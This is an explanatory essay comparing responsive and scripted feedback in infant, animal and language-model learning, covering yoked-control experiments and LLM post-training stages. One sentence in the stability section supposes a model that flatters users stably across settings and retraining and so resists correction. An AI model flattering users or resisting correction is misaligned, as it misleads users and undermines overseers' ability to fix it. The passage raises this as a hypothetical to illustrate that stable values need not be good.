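# Whether learning agents need responsive rather than scripted feedback to acquire stable values

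## What do responsive feedback and stable values mean?

Responsive feedback depends on the learner who receives it. Scripted feedback follows a plan made beforehand, or a schedule the learner cannot affect. Developmental psychologists have long compared the two in infants and young animals to find out how much of early learning requires a responsive partner. The contrast also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers teach AI systems much of their conduct from stored datasets, which stay the same whatever the system does. Some people suspect that this training is a kind of deprivation that makes the systems' values fragile. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "responsive" and "stable" mean, and each word has several meanings.

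A one-year-old reaches for a ball and says "ba", and her father says "Yes, the ball!" and rolls it to her. A second child hears a recording of the same father saying the same words while she babbles about something else. A language model, a program that produces text by predicting one piece of a word at a time, is trained on a file of paired answers with the better answer in each pair marked. Other models wrote all of the answers, so none of the marks judge anything this model wrote. Do the second child and the model lack something they need to acquire lasting values, do they just learn more slowly, or do they lack nothing that matters?

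### Three senses of "responsive"

Feedback is *contingent* when its occurrence or content depends on what the learner has just done, as with the father's reply but not the recording.

The second sense comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A system's *policy* is the learned rule that determines what it does or says in each situation. Training data are *on-policy* when the current version of the system produced them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the whole field by whether the model learns from text its current version produced or from text that came from somewhere else.

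Feedback is *adaptive*, finally, when it comes from a teacher who adjusts to what the learner knows, needs or has misunderstood.

A good parent does all of this at once, which is probably why people don't separate the senses in ordinary talk. But feedback can easily be responsive in one sense and not another. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* describes an experiment with 8-month-olds in which the mother said "Yes, good!" every time her infant produced an action. Her words were contingent on what the infant did but took no account of what the infant needed. If a tutor sees from a pupil's exam that she confuses area with perimeter and records a lesson on that, the lesson is adaptive, but nothing the pupil does while watching will change it. Developers do much the same when they notice that a model handles some kind of request badly and write a fixed set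 of example answers to correct it.

Whether feedback is on-policy is also separate from whether it depends on what the model did. A developer could sample answers from the current model and score each one by tossing a coin. The data would be on-policy, but the scores would not depend on the answers. The reverse case is more common. People rate a model's answers, and developers keep using those ratings after the model has changed. Each rating depended on an answer, but *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that answers from the starting model count as off-policy data for every later version.

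A person in the room is not necessarily responsive. In *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018), a speaker sat with toddlers and behaved just as she did in an unresponsive video, where she looked at the camera and smiled at scripted times.

### The yoked control

Suppose children with responsive parents learn to talk earlier. Responsiveness might not be the cause, because their parents may also talk more or talk better. A yoked control can separate these explanations. One learner controls some events, and a second receives the same events without controlling them. If the first learns more, the amount and kind of input cannot explain the difference, because both received the same input.

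Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021), in *Did I just do that?*, built a tablet app that shows a coloured shape on a black screen within 160 milliseconds of an infant starting to vocalise. The shape moves for as long as the sound lasts and grows as the sound gets louder. Thirty infants of about six and a half months played with the app for five minutes. The researchers then played each infant's sound recording back to the app, made a video of the resulting display, and showed it to one of thirty infants in a control group. The app picks each shape, its colours and its starting size at random, so the two infants in a pair did not see identical pictures. But the shapes appeared at the same points in the session, lasted as long, and grew and shrank with the same sounds, even though only the first infant's voice controlled them.

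In the first comparison, which adjusted for how much each infant had vocalised during a play session beforehand, the two groups were about equally vocal (p = .90). But infants who controlled the screen produced an average of 64% of their vocalisations in the second half of the session, against 48% for their partners in the control group. Of the 30 infants who controlled the screen, 25 became more vocal as the session went on, compared with 14 of the 29 infants in the control group who made any sound. The researchers chose this second measure after looking at the counts for ten of the infants, which weakens the evidence, though the difference remained when they excluded those ten. The result suggests that infants can pick up a contingency in five minutes from a screen that is not a person and does not adapt to anything.

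Yoking equalises what the learners receive, but it cannot equalise how much attention they pay. Among the infants whom the researchers filmed with a wide-angle camera, those who controlled the screen looked at the adults' faces about 21 times, while their partners did so about 8 times. The experimenter knew which group each infant was in, so the researchers asked two coders to guess the group from the experimenter's face alone, and the coders did no better than chance.

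Bright shapes may excite some infants into making noise. If an excitable infant controls the screen, she makes a sound, gets a shape, grows more excited and makes another sound, so her count rises even though she has learned nothing about cause and effect. Her yoked partner cannot enter this loop because the partner's sounds do not affect the screen. A difference between their counts would then show that control over the screen mattered, but not that the infant had noticed she had it.

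What the control condition removes also matters. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Goldstein and Schwade varied the timing of mothers' speech by asking them to speak to their infants either after the infants babbled or at other times. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes a word-learning experiment in which an experimenter taught two-year-olds made-up verbs such as "meeping" face to face, over video chat, or through a recording of the experimenter's video chat with another child. The replies in the recording fit the other child's remarks and timing. The language model with its file of other models' answers is most like the child watching the recording.

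### Values, skills and habits

Nearly everything so far concerns skills, such as babbling, using words and making shapes appear, rather than values. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separated skill from virtue by considering deliberate mistakes. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is a better pianist than one who can't help it, but someone who deceives on purpose is not more honest than someone who misleads by accident. An agent can use a skill, misuse it or leave it unused, and its values strongly influence which it does.

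Habits are harder to tell from values because a habit can be just as regular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts a deeply entrenched virtue with the habit of drinking tea, and strongly emphasizes a person's reasons for acting. A shopkeeper who deals honestly only for fear of being caught is not an honest person. This matters for prediction because the shopkeeper may stop dealing honestly once there is no risk of detection.

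The psychologist Schwartz (2022), whose list of ten basic values researchers now also apply to language models, holds that values refer to desirable goals, apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions, and are ranked by importance. Behaviour can reveal all four features, but Schwartz also ties values to feeling, which nobody yet knows how to check in a language model. A workable definition for both children and machines leaves out feeling and describes a value as an evaluative disposition, a standing tendency to rank options by some standard. An agent's values show most clearly in what it gives up when two standards conflict.

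*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested language models on scenarios with four possible actions, each expressing a different value, and named one value as the target. In one task the model had to select the action that fits the target, and in another it had to adopt the value. A model could do very well on the first task, which tests skill, while being indifferent to the value. Even adopting the value in the second task is not the same as holding it, because the model does so on request.

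Learning a skill, acquiring a value, and keeping that value are different outcomes, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the others.

### Three tests of stability

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* lists robustness across situations and persistence over time as separate marks of a character trait. It gives the example of a person who tells her friends the truth but lies to her parents and teachers, and so is not honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* describes a related distinction made by the philosopher John Doris. He calls a trait consistent if it shows in conditions that differ widely in how much they encourage it, and stable if it shows on repeated trials of similar conditions.

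*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes between how much an AI model's answers vary when researchers run the same prompt many times and how much they vary when researchers change irrelevant details of the prompt. A model might give the same answer a hundred times to one wording and the opposite answer to another.

The first test of a stable value, then, is whether it holds *across situations*. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a comparison of nine models on eleven traits in five deployment contexts. If a trait belonged to the model alone, the order of the nine models on that trait ought to be the same in every context. Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 when all the orderings match and 0 when they have nothing in common, averaged 0.66, with a low of 0.36 for fear and a high of 0.90 for surprise. Every model changed places on at least one trait. Some of what looks like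 a model's character therefore belongs to the setting. (Fear and surprise are nearer to tone than to values, so the result bears on values only indirectly.)

The second test is whether the value holds under pressure. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured each of Schwartz's ten values under four kinds of framing at five levels of pressure. It modelled the shift in a value as χp − γp², where p is the pressure, χ is the initial sensitivity and γ captures how the response slows as pressure rises. Taken literally, the formula implies that the value drifts back towards its starting point once p passes χ/(2γ), so it is best read as a summary of the range tested.

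Challenging an agent's commitments can reveal differences in stability that a single question would miss. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested beliefs to which a model assigned matching probabilities by challenging them repeatedly in conversation. Beliefs that had scored lower on a separate measure of stability moved further, on average, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area. These beliefs were about matters such as where cities are, so values may behave differently.

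The third test is whether the value survives later training. For people, the corresponding test is time. A soldier who has been brave for years does not stop being brave overnight. A language model's internal settings change only when someone trains it again, and further training can dislodge its values even when it is meant to teach something unrelated. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) tracks how much a model's values change, and when, over the stages of training that follow the first.

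A value can pass all of these tests without being perfectly consistent. A person who lies once can still be honest, because a disposition only makes behavior likely. A value that passes also doesn't have to be good. Vices are lasting dispositions too, and courage, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, lets a desperado do far more wicked things than a timid man could. A model that flattered its users in every setting, under every challenge and after every round of retraining would have a very stable value and would be very hard to correct.

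### How developers train a language model

In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it at each point to make the next token (a word or piece of a word) more probable. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn, so three tokens at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. The model also predicts each new token from the ones it has already produced. One odd token early on can therefore leave it predicting from text unlike anything in its training examples, which is the main reason it matters whose text a model learns from.

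*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) repeats the procedure on example answers written by people or stronger models, so the model learns to answer requests instead of continuing them.

In a *preference comparison*, a human or AI judge marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A stored collection of such pairs is a preference dataset. One that Gao and colleagues describe, HH-RLHF, contains 170,000 chats in which an AI system gave two replies and a person marked the better one. Developers can train a model directly on the stored pairs, using a loss function that favours the preferred answer.

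Alternatively, they can use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers in place of a human. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which they measure by KL divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a model answered "yes" rather than "no" to a question half the time before training and nine times in ten afterwards, the divergence of new from old is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if nothing had changed.

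Developers also use *reinforcement learning in task environments*. The model gets a mathematics problem, a program to repair or a simulated computer to work in. It acts, often over many steps, and an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, determines the reward. Zhao and colleagues describe how current systems increasingly combine these stages. Developers may also return to an earlier stage after a later one.

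| Stage | Who produces the text? | Does the feedback depend on what the model writes? | What is fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people | No | The whole text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or other models | No | The example answers |
| Stored preference comparisons | Usually other models or an earlier version | No | The answers and the marks |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The model itself | Yes | Usually the scoring rule, which comes from past judgements |
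| Reinforcement learning in task environments | The model itself | Yes | Usually the tasks and the checks |

Gao and colleagues stress that the preference algorithm in the third row can also run on live judgements of the model's own new answers, which makes the feedback responsive. No row requires a teacher who works out what the model has misunderstood. When feedback is adapted to the model, it is largely because developers study the model's failures and change the data for the next round.

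Even a fixed text corrects each model according to its own errors. Gao and colleagues write these fine-tuning and reinforcement methods as a single formula, in which the change to the model is an average, over the answers in the data, of a coefficient multiplied by the direction that makes each answer more probable. The source of the answers determines whether training is on-policy, and contingent feedback enters through the coefficient. But the direction depends on the current model in every case, and the same is true of pretraining. If the model already gives the next token a probability of 0.99, the correction is tiny, and at 0.01 it is large. A child who guesses the next word of a recorded story and hears that she was wrong is in much the same position. This responsiveness is limited, since the next word would have been the same whatever she guessed.

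Alan Turing (1950) suggested programming a child's mind and educating it instead of programming an adult's, an idea that resembles present proposals to raise AI like a child. Turing thought the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, showed that the particular senses mattered little so long as there was "communication in both directions between teacher and pupil". Rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. If the teacher has no other channel, Turing argued, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give instructions in a language. The same limit means that feedback responding to a model's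 own answer often carries less information than a scripted example. A pass-or-fail mark from a software test carries at most one bit, however long the answer, while a stored example answer supplies a correction at every token.

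## Do infants learn more from a partner who responds?

Caregivers respond to babies long before the babies can talk. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* (Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek, 2024) reports that in all eleven countries Bornstein and colleagues examined, mothers mostly replied within two seconds of the end of their child's utterance. It also describes longitudinal work by Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, in which children of the most responsive tenth of caregivers reached milestones such as first words four to six months before children of the least responsive tenth.

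That is a large gap, but babies who make interesting sounds may draw more replies. Experiments that change only the timing of the replies therefore provide better evidence.

### What a mother's timing does to babbling

Young male brown-headed cowbirds learn their songs partly from adult females, which do not sing. When a female hears a song she prefers, she makes a small stroke of the wing, and the young males adjust their singing accordingly. This led Goldstein, King and West (2003) to ask whether a mother's smile has a similar effect on a baby's babbling.

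Thirty mothers and their infants, aged about eight months, took part in the study, with fifteen pairs in each of two groups. Each pair spent half an hour getting used to a playroom and returned the next day for three ten-minute periods. In the first period, mother and baby played freely. In the second, mothers in one group responded as soon as their baby made a sound by smiling, moving closer and touching the baby, without speaking. Mothers in the other, yoked group did the same things when the experimenter told them to, regardless of what their own baby was doing. In the last period, all the pairs played freely again.

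Babies who got well-timed smiles and touches began almost at once to produce more syllables such as "da" and "gu", according to Science News' *Babble Rousers*. They also breathed more deeply as they vocalised, which made their sounds clearer and less nasal. The yoked group's babbling stayed the same through all three periods, according to a KSL column on the study. The mothers said nothing during the second period, so the babies could not have been copying them.

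The improvement continued after the treatment ended, though the researchers followed it for only ten minutes. Both groups vocalised less in this last period, but the babies who had received timed responses still produced more syllables and better-formed sounds. By then all the mothers were free to respond as they normally would, so the difference must have come from the earlier period, perhaps reinforced by mothers who replied more warmly to better babbling.

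Whether reward can explain the result depends on which sounds the mothers responded to. Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, treat it as a case of operant conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more common because a reward follows it. That explanation works well if the mothers rewarded only the more speech-like sounds, as the KSL column says they did. But Science News and Sturdy and Nicoladis themselves describe the mothers responding to the babies' vocalisations in general. If so, mothers smiled at a grunt just as they did at a "da", and simple reward would predict more babbling but not explain why it became more speech-like. Perhaps babies who discover that their sounds have an effect try out a wider range of them.

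In Goldstein and Schwade's 2008 experiment, mothers spoke to their nine-and-a-half-month-old infants either just after the infants babbled or at other times. Some mothers said a long, fully voiced vowel, and others said a word that alternated consonants and vowels. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* reports that infants who heard vowels in reply produced more vowels of that kind, and infants who heard words in reply produced more consonant–vowel syllables. Infants who heard their mothers' speech at unrelated moments did not adopt its patterns.

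But the infants did not pick up their mothers' particular sounds. *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* reports that the new babbling shared the "phonological form but not phonetic content" of the mothers' speech. A baby whose mother answers with "doggy" might produce more strings like "baba", which have the same alternating structure but different consonants and vowels. This is more than mimicry, because the baby has to extract a pattern from several replies and apply it to her own sounds. Keren‐Portnoy and colleagues note, however, that Fagan and Doveikis found no evidence that infants' vocal behaviour matures in response to adult speech.

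### Does the response have to come from a person?

In Keren-Portnoy and colleagues' own experiment, six-month-olds used their voices to make coloured shapes appear on a tablet, so the response was neither social nor spoken. In 21 of 29 pairs, the infant who controlled the shapes still did a larger share of her vocalising in the second half of the session than her yoked partner did of hers. But the researchers measured how often the infants vocalised, not how mature the sounds were, and a coloured shape gives a baby no syllable pattern to learn.

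How quickly a partner responds may matter more for infants' learning than how friendly the partner is. Keren‐Portnoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Millar in which infants of six to eight months set off lights and sounds by moving an arm. The infants learned less when the response came one or two seconds late, and did not learn at all when it came three seconds late.

Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, used a plush monkey that moves its head and repeats any sound it picks up. Thirty infants aged five to six months sat facing the monkey, with the adults out of sight, and vocalised more and more over three minutes. The experimenter then switched the monkey off. When a learned behaviour stops working, infants often do it more for a while and then give up, a pattern called an *extinction burst*. Average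 vocalisation rose and then fell in this way, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

The first result is also weaker than it looks. No comparison group met a monkey that talked on a schedule, so the infants may just have become more excited. Diprossimo and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial agent with no grasp of cause and effect could show the same rise. They also excluded 25 other infants, nearly all because of fussing or crying.

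In *mobile* experiments, a ribbon ties one of a baby's ankles to a hanging toy, so kicks with that leg move the toy. Excitement alone should increase kicking in both legs, so a larger increase in the tied leg suggests that the baby has noticed its effect. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (2026) reports that three-month-olds in Tajikistan increased their kicking more in the leg that moved the toy, and became frustrated when kicking no longer moved it. These infants had spent most of their lives in traditional cradles that bind the limbs. Infants can apparently still notice their effect on things after months with few chances to do so.

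Goldstein and collaborators placed more than sixty infants of seven and eight months in a playroom with either a remote-controlled car or an adult stranger, according to The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*. For some infants, the car responded to babbling by rolling forward and playing a vowel sound, about as often as the infant's caregiver would have replied. The stranger responded with a similar sound, a smile and a touch on the shoulder. For the other infants, the car or stranger did these things on a schedule unrelated to their babbling. After ten minutes, the car or stranger stopped responding for two minutes.

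Infants in every group became more vocal during the silence, and the increase was largest among those who had played with the responsive car. They babbled at the car, grabbed it and moved it about, while infants in the other groups looked more to their caregivers. Since infants with unresponsive partners also became more vocal, some of the effect must be a reaction to a partner going quiet. The difference between the groups suggests that infants who had played with the responsive car had learned to expect it to respond.

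One possible reason infants react more strongly when a car stops responding than when a person does is that they have already met many people who fail to reply. Caregivers answer only about 50% to 60% of babbling, so a silent stranger is not very new to them. The infants had known the car for only ten minutes, and in that time it had responded reliably. Novelty alone cannot explain the stronger reaction, because the car that moved at random was just as new.

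Goldstein concludes that babies may start out with little more than "a contingency detector" and learn from there what to pay attention to. That may well be right about attention, but an infant who expects a car to answer has not yet learned any speech from it. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) tested how infants and adults judged a novel entity that had a contingent, communicative exchange with an experimenter. Whether they saw it as an agent with intentions depended on the social context as well as the contingency.

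A response therefore doesn't have to be social to make an infant vocalise more or come to expect an answer. It presumably has to contain speech to teach speech patterns, but nobody has shown that the speech must come from a person, and the car's vowels suggest an easy way to test this. Goldstein doubts that the car would have the same effect on two-year-olds, who have a firmer idea of what can talk.

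### Live and recorded partners

The *double-video* method, which Murray and Trevarthen pioneered, also removes responsiveness but keeps the same partner. A mother and baby first see and hear each other live through cameras and screens. The experimenters then show the baby a recording of the mother from earlier in the same session. Her face, voice and smiles are the same, but she is responding to what the baby did a few minutes ago.

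Murray and Trevarthen's infants, about two months old, looked away more during the replay and seemed puzzled or upset. The result is disputed at that age, and Rochat, Neisser and Marian (1998), in *Are Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?*, found no such difference. Tiredness may also explain the reaction, because the replay has to come after the live exchange. Even if babies do notice the difference, that doesn't show they learn less from the replay.

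Yamamoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2009), in *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the "Uncanny Valley"*, avoided the problem of order by replaying the robot's responses to a different child. A small yellow robot called Keepon nodded, turned and made sounds in response to eight children aged two and three. It then repeated each recorded sequence for another child of the same sex and nearly the same age. Both groups looked at the robot for about the same total time, but children with the replayed robot lost interest over the session, while those with the responsive robot kept looking. If contingency keeps a child's attention on a partner for longer, that alone could help her learn.

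The best-known comparison of live and recorded teaching tested whether infants could learn to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds. Young infants can tell apart speech sounds from any language, but they get worse at distinguishing foreign ones during the second half of their first year. Kuhl and colleagues (2003) attribute the decline to "neural commitment", meaning that the brain's tuning to the native language interferes with hearing others. They gave American nine-month-olds twelve sessions in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with them, while a control group had twelve sessions in English. Afterwards, the Mandarin group was better than the control group at telling apart two Mandarin consonants. Infants who had the same speakers and materials only on video or audio did no better than infants who had heard no Mandarin.

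Kuhl later proposed that the social brain "gates" language learning. Infants learn the statistical patterns of speech, in this account, but a social partner guides their attention and arousal and supplies the right information at the right time. The Mandarin experiment fits this proposal well, but it does not show that responsiveness is the important factor. A person in the room is also three-dimensional, can be touched, and is more interesting to most babies than a screen, so switching to video removed these features along with responsiveness.

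Comparing video chat with recorded video is a cleaner test, because the responsive and unresponsive partners are both on a screen. In the experiment with made-up verbs such as "meeping", two-year-olds learned the verbs face to face and over video chat, but not from a recording of someone else's chat. Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley suggest a possible reason in *Temporal Contingency Augments Attention to a Referent in a Word Learning Task*. A well-timed response makes an infant look more at the object being named, and an infant who is looking at something else will have trouble learning that object's name.

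Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning From Video*, combined studies of children up to the age of six and found that, on average, they learned about half a standard deviation less from video than face to face. The gap was smaller for older children, who can often work out what a recorded speaker is talking about and keep watching without encouragement. This suggests that a responsive partner partly makes up for abilities that the youngest learners lack.

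### Twin monkeys with different parents

Most of the experiments with human infants last minutes. Researchers can control the feedback an animal gets for longer, and marmosets suit this work because their infants start with noisy, immature calls and their parents call back to them. Varella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A mechanism for punctuating equilibria during mammalian vocal development*, reanalysed an experiment on three pairs of non-identical twins. From the first day after birth, one twin in each pair spent up to an hour roughly every other day with a computer that played a parent's call after every contact call the infant made. The other twin got a reply to 10% of its calls. Between sessions, both twins lived with their families.

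Varella and colleagues estimated when the calls matured by combining several acoustic features into a single score and fitting an S-shaped curve to it. The curve reached its turning point on day 9.0 (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 10.2) for the twins who always got replies and on day 25.5 (13.5 to 33.7) for the twins who got few replies.

Ten other marmosets, raised without this manipulation, made the change at about day 21. That is inside the wide interval for the twins who received few replies, but well outside the interval for the twins who received constant replies. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that frequent feedback speeds up development than that sparse feedback slows it down. Both sets of twins eventually developed mature calls.

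Six animals is a very small sample, and the twin who got more replies probably also heard more parental calls, since the design did not equalise the amount. A yoked twin, who heard just as many calls but not in response to its own, would have separated the effect of replies from the effect of hearing more calls. *Vocal development in a Waddington landscape* found that a marmoset's growth rate did not influence how likely its parents were to respond, which gives some reassurance that healthy, fast-growing infants were not simply calling more and so attracting more replies.

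Not all species show such a direct effect. Greater sac-winged bat pups also babble, and *Maternal behavior influences vocal practice and learning processes* (2025) reports that they practised more when their mothers were more active towards them. But maternal feedback did not directly correlate with how many kinds of syllable a pup ended up with. Mothers may help mostly by keeping the pups practising.

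### Learning without replies

Much of the early evidence for social feedback came from experiments in which an adult smiled at, touched and clucked to three-month-olds whenever they made a sound. The infants vocalised more, and researchers took this to mean that the attention had acted as a reward. Bloom and Esposito (1975), in *Social Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, pointed out that a friendly adult might make babies vocalise whatever the timing of the attention. They compared attention given in response to infants' sounds with the same kind of attention given regardless of what the infants did, and vocalising rose about as much in both cases.

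Research on animals helps explain why this can happen. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at fixed times whatever they did, and the birds began to turn in circles or toss their heads. Skinner called this superstition and thought that each bird was repeating whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews later experiments that mostly count against this explanation. Different pigeons did much the same things, and their behaviour looked like ordinary foraging. Regular feeding seems to bring out foraging without rewarding any particular act, and a smiling adult could bring out cooing in the same way.

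Bloom and Esposito's result is a serious problem for any study that only counts sounds, and it fits the tablet experiment, where the two groups vocalised about equally overall. It is less of a problem for studies of how speech-like the sounds are. *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* cites research in which contingent vocal replies raised the proportion of mature, syllable-like sounds even at three months. The 2003 and 2008 babbling experiments also found changes in the form of the sounds, but only when responses were well timed. Most likely, attention of any kind gets babies to make sounds, and its timing affects what kind of sounds they make.

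More replies are not always better. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* is based on recordings of families at home. Infants had smaller vocabularies when adults more often echoed their less speech-like sounds, and larger ones when the echoes came between two speech-like sounds. Replying to immature sounds might give babies less reason to improve them. But parents of slower talkers also have more immature sounds to reply to, and a correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

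Children can also learn from speech addressed to other people. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* cites an estimate that eleven-month-olds hear about 300 utterances an hour addressed to them and another 500 addressed to somebody else. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001), in *Learning Words Through Overhearing*, showed that children of about two can learn the name of a new object from a conversation between two adults. The adults' replies did not depend on what the child did. However, two-year-olds are much older than the infants in the babbling experiments and already know many of the other words in such a conversation.

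Differences between cultures provide broader evidence against the idea that children need conversation with a responsive adult to learn language. Sturdy and Nicoladis cite research in Western Samoa, where parents did not simplify their speech for young children, and in other communities where parents do not speak directly to children until the children start to speak. All typically developing children in these places still learn to talk.

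Evidence from communities where adults rarely address infants shows that a child can do without being talked to, but it shows less about whether she can do without any response at all. An adult who doesn't speak to a baby may still pick her up when she cries, and older children may play with her all day. The mothers in the 2003 experiment changed their babies' babbling without saying a word.

Replies can speed up learning even where they aren't necessary for it. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek describe an intervention by McGillion and colleagues, who taught caregivers of one-year-olds to notice what the child was interested in and talk about it. By eighteen months, children from poorer families whose caregivers had the training were on average four months ahead in vocabulary of similar children whose caregivers had not. The training covered adapting to the child as well as responding promptly, so it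 doesn't isolate contingency, but the result suggests that the benefits can extend beyond a single laboratory session.

A bigger vocabulary, clearer syllables and the ability to distinguish Mandarin consonants are skills rather than values. None of these researchers tested what the infants came to care about, or whether they kept caring about it when that meant giving something up, so the experiments don't show whether responsive partners help children acquire or keep values.

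## What happens to animals raised where nothing responds to them?

Researchers have kept young animals for weeks or months in surroundings they could not control. This is much closer to a test of deprivation than the infant studies, in which a baby in the yoked control group spends a few minutes watching a screen she cannot control and then goes home to parents who respond to her.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

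Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked about freely, while the other rode in a carriage that a mechanical linkage moved to match. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten's view changed in response to its own steps.

Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other. The walkers told the two sides apart, but the riders gave no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to develop visually guided behaviour.

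Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe a follow-up in which Held's team let former riders walk for a few hours a day. The kittens recovered, learning to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface, but they needed more hours than kittens that had always walked. Riding may therefore have done harm of its own, perhaps by teaching the kittens that their movements made no difference to what they saw.

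In another follow-up, each kitten had one eye open while it walked and the other eye open while it rode. When it later used the eye that had been open during walking, it stretched out its paws correctly and passed the visual cliff test. With the other eye, the same kitten failed both. Timidity or weak legs would have caused trouble with either eye, so the deficit must have been in the link between what that eye saw and how the legs moved.

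Other researchers had trouble reproducing the carousel result, and one team suspected that the riders had been less attentive to their surroundings. The team worked with kittens that could not walk around. Some watched toy cars race round a track, and others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups later told the two sides of the visual cliff apart, but kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with less to hold their attention did not.

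The toy car result is more surprising, because the cars went round whatever the kittens did. If the result is right, a kitten can learn about depth from an interesting scripted scene, and its own movement helps largely by keeping it alert. This could also explain the experiment with one eye open at a time, because a kitten that paid less attention while riding would have learned less through the eye that was open then.

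Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, object that even the kittens watching toy cars could move their heads and eyes. Those movements changed what they saw, so none of these kittens lived in a wholly unresponsive world. The paper also repeats a more basic doubt about the visual cliff, that the riders may have seen the drop as well as the walkers did but not learned how to move their legs in response.

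A newer experiment that Froese and Ortiz-Garin describe used pairs of mice, each with its head fixed in front of a screen and its feet on a large trackball. One mouse controlled the scene by walking. The other mouse's screen and ball moved exactly as the first mouse's did, regardless of what the second mouse did, and the part of its brain that processes vision did not develop normally. This mouse lost both control of the scene and the regularity that would have let it learn how walking changes the view, since the scene might move one way the first time it tried to walk and another way the next. Either loss could have caused the abnormal development.

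This is a problem for yoked controls in general. A yoked animal that keeps acting gets no responses to its actions and also meets a stream of events unrelated to them, which may be more confusing than no events at all.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to remove people's control over their movement while keeping the regular link between movement and sensation. In each of 35 pairs, two blindfolded adults held devices attached to the same sliding bar. The devices vibrated according to their distance from the objects above them. One adult moved the bar and the other went along with it, so both had the same movements and nearly the same sensations. The researchers found no evidence that the people who moved the bar were better at judging which of two objects was wider. But adults already know a great deal about how movement relates to touch, so the result may not apply to a kitten raised in the dark.

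What the learner controls may also matter. Held's team gave adults prism goggles that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked about in the goggles learned to correct for the shift, but people who drove themselves around in a wheelchair did not. The kittens with go-carts did learn from equally indirect control, so indirect control doesn't always prevent learning. Bermejo and colleagues expect the wheelchair users would have adapted with more practice.

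Bermejo and colleagues regard some kind of activity as essential to perceptual learning, but they report that most of the researchers who debated Held's work on adaptation came to think that moving oneself was helpful but not necessary. The question is difficult partly because "active" has several meanings. An animal can start a movement, control it as it continues, or merely monitor what happens. The kittens with toy cars moved their heads and eyes but otherwise did little more than monitor, and they still learned.

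### Monkeys with working levers

Judging depth is a skill. Experiments on monkeys come somewhat nearer to character, because they measured how fearful or adventurous the animals became.

Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986, *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*) raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four, starting in the second month of life. Monkeys in two groups could work devices that delivered food, water and treats. Two yoked groups had devices that did nothing, but they received whatever the monkeys with working devices earned, at the same moment. The last group lived in a standard laboratory cage with no devices and less variety in its rewards.

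Testing began in the second half of the monkeys' first year. Those that had controlled their rewards showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys did, and explored a playroom more. When the researchers separated the monkeys from their companions, those that had controlled their rewards also seemed to cope better, but only if they had some way of actively coping. Otherwise, they reacted like the yoked monkeys.

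On most measures, the yoked monkeys did not differ from the group in the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues therefore attribute the results to the benefits of control rather than to harm from months of rewards that came regardless of what the monkeys did. The comparison also counts against variety as the explanation, since the yoked monkeys had more varied rewards than the standard group but were mostly no better off.

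But the infants in standard laboratory cages also grew up without mothers and had few things to control, so the yoked monkeys may have matched them because both groups were deprived. The experiment shows only that adding uncontrollable treats to a poor environment did little further damage.

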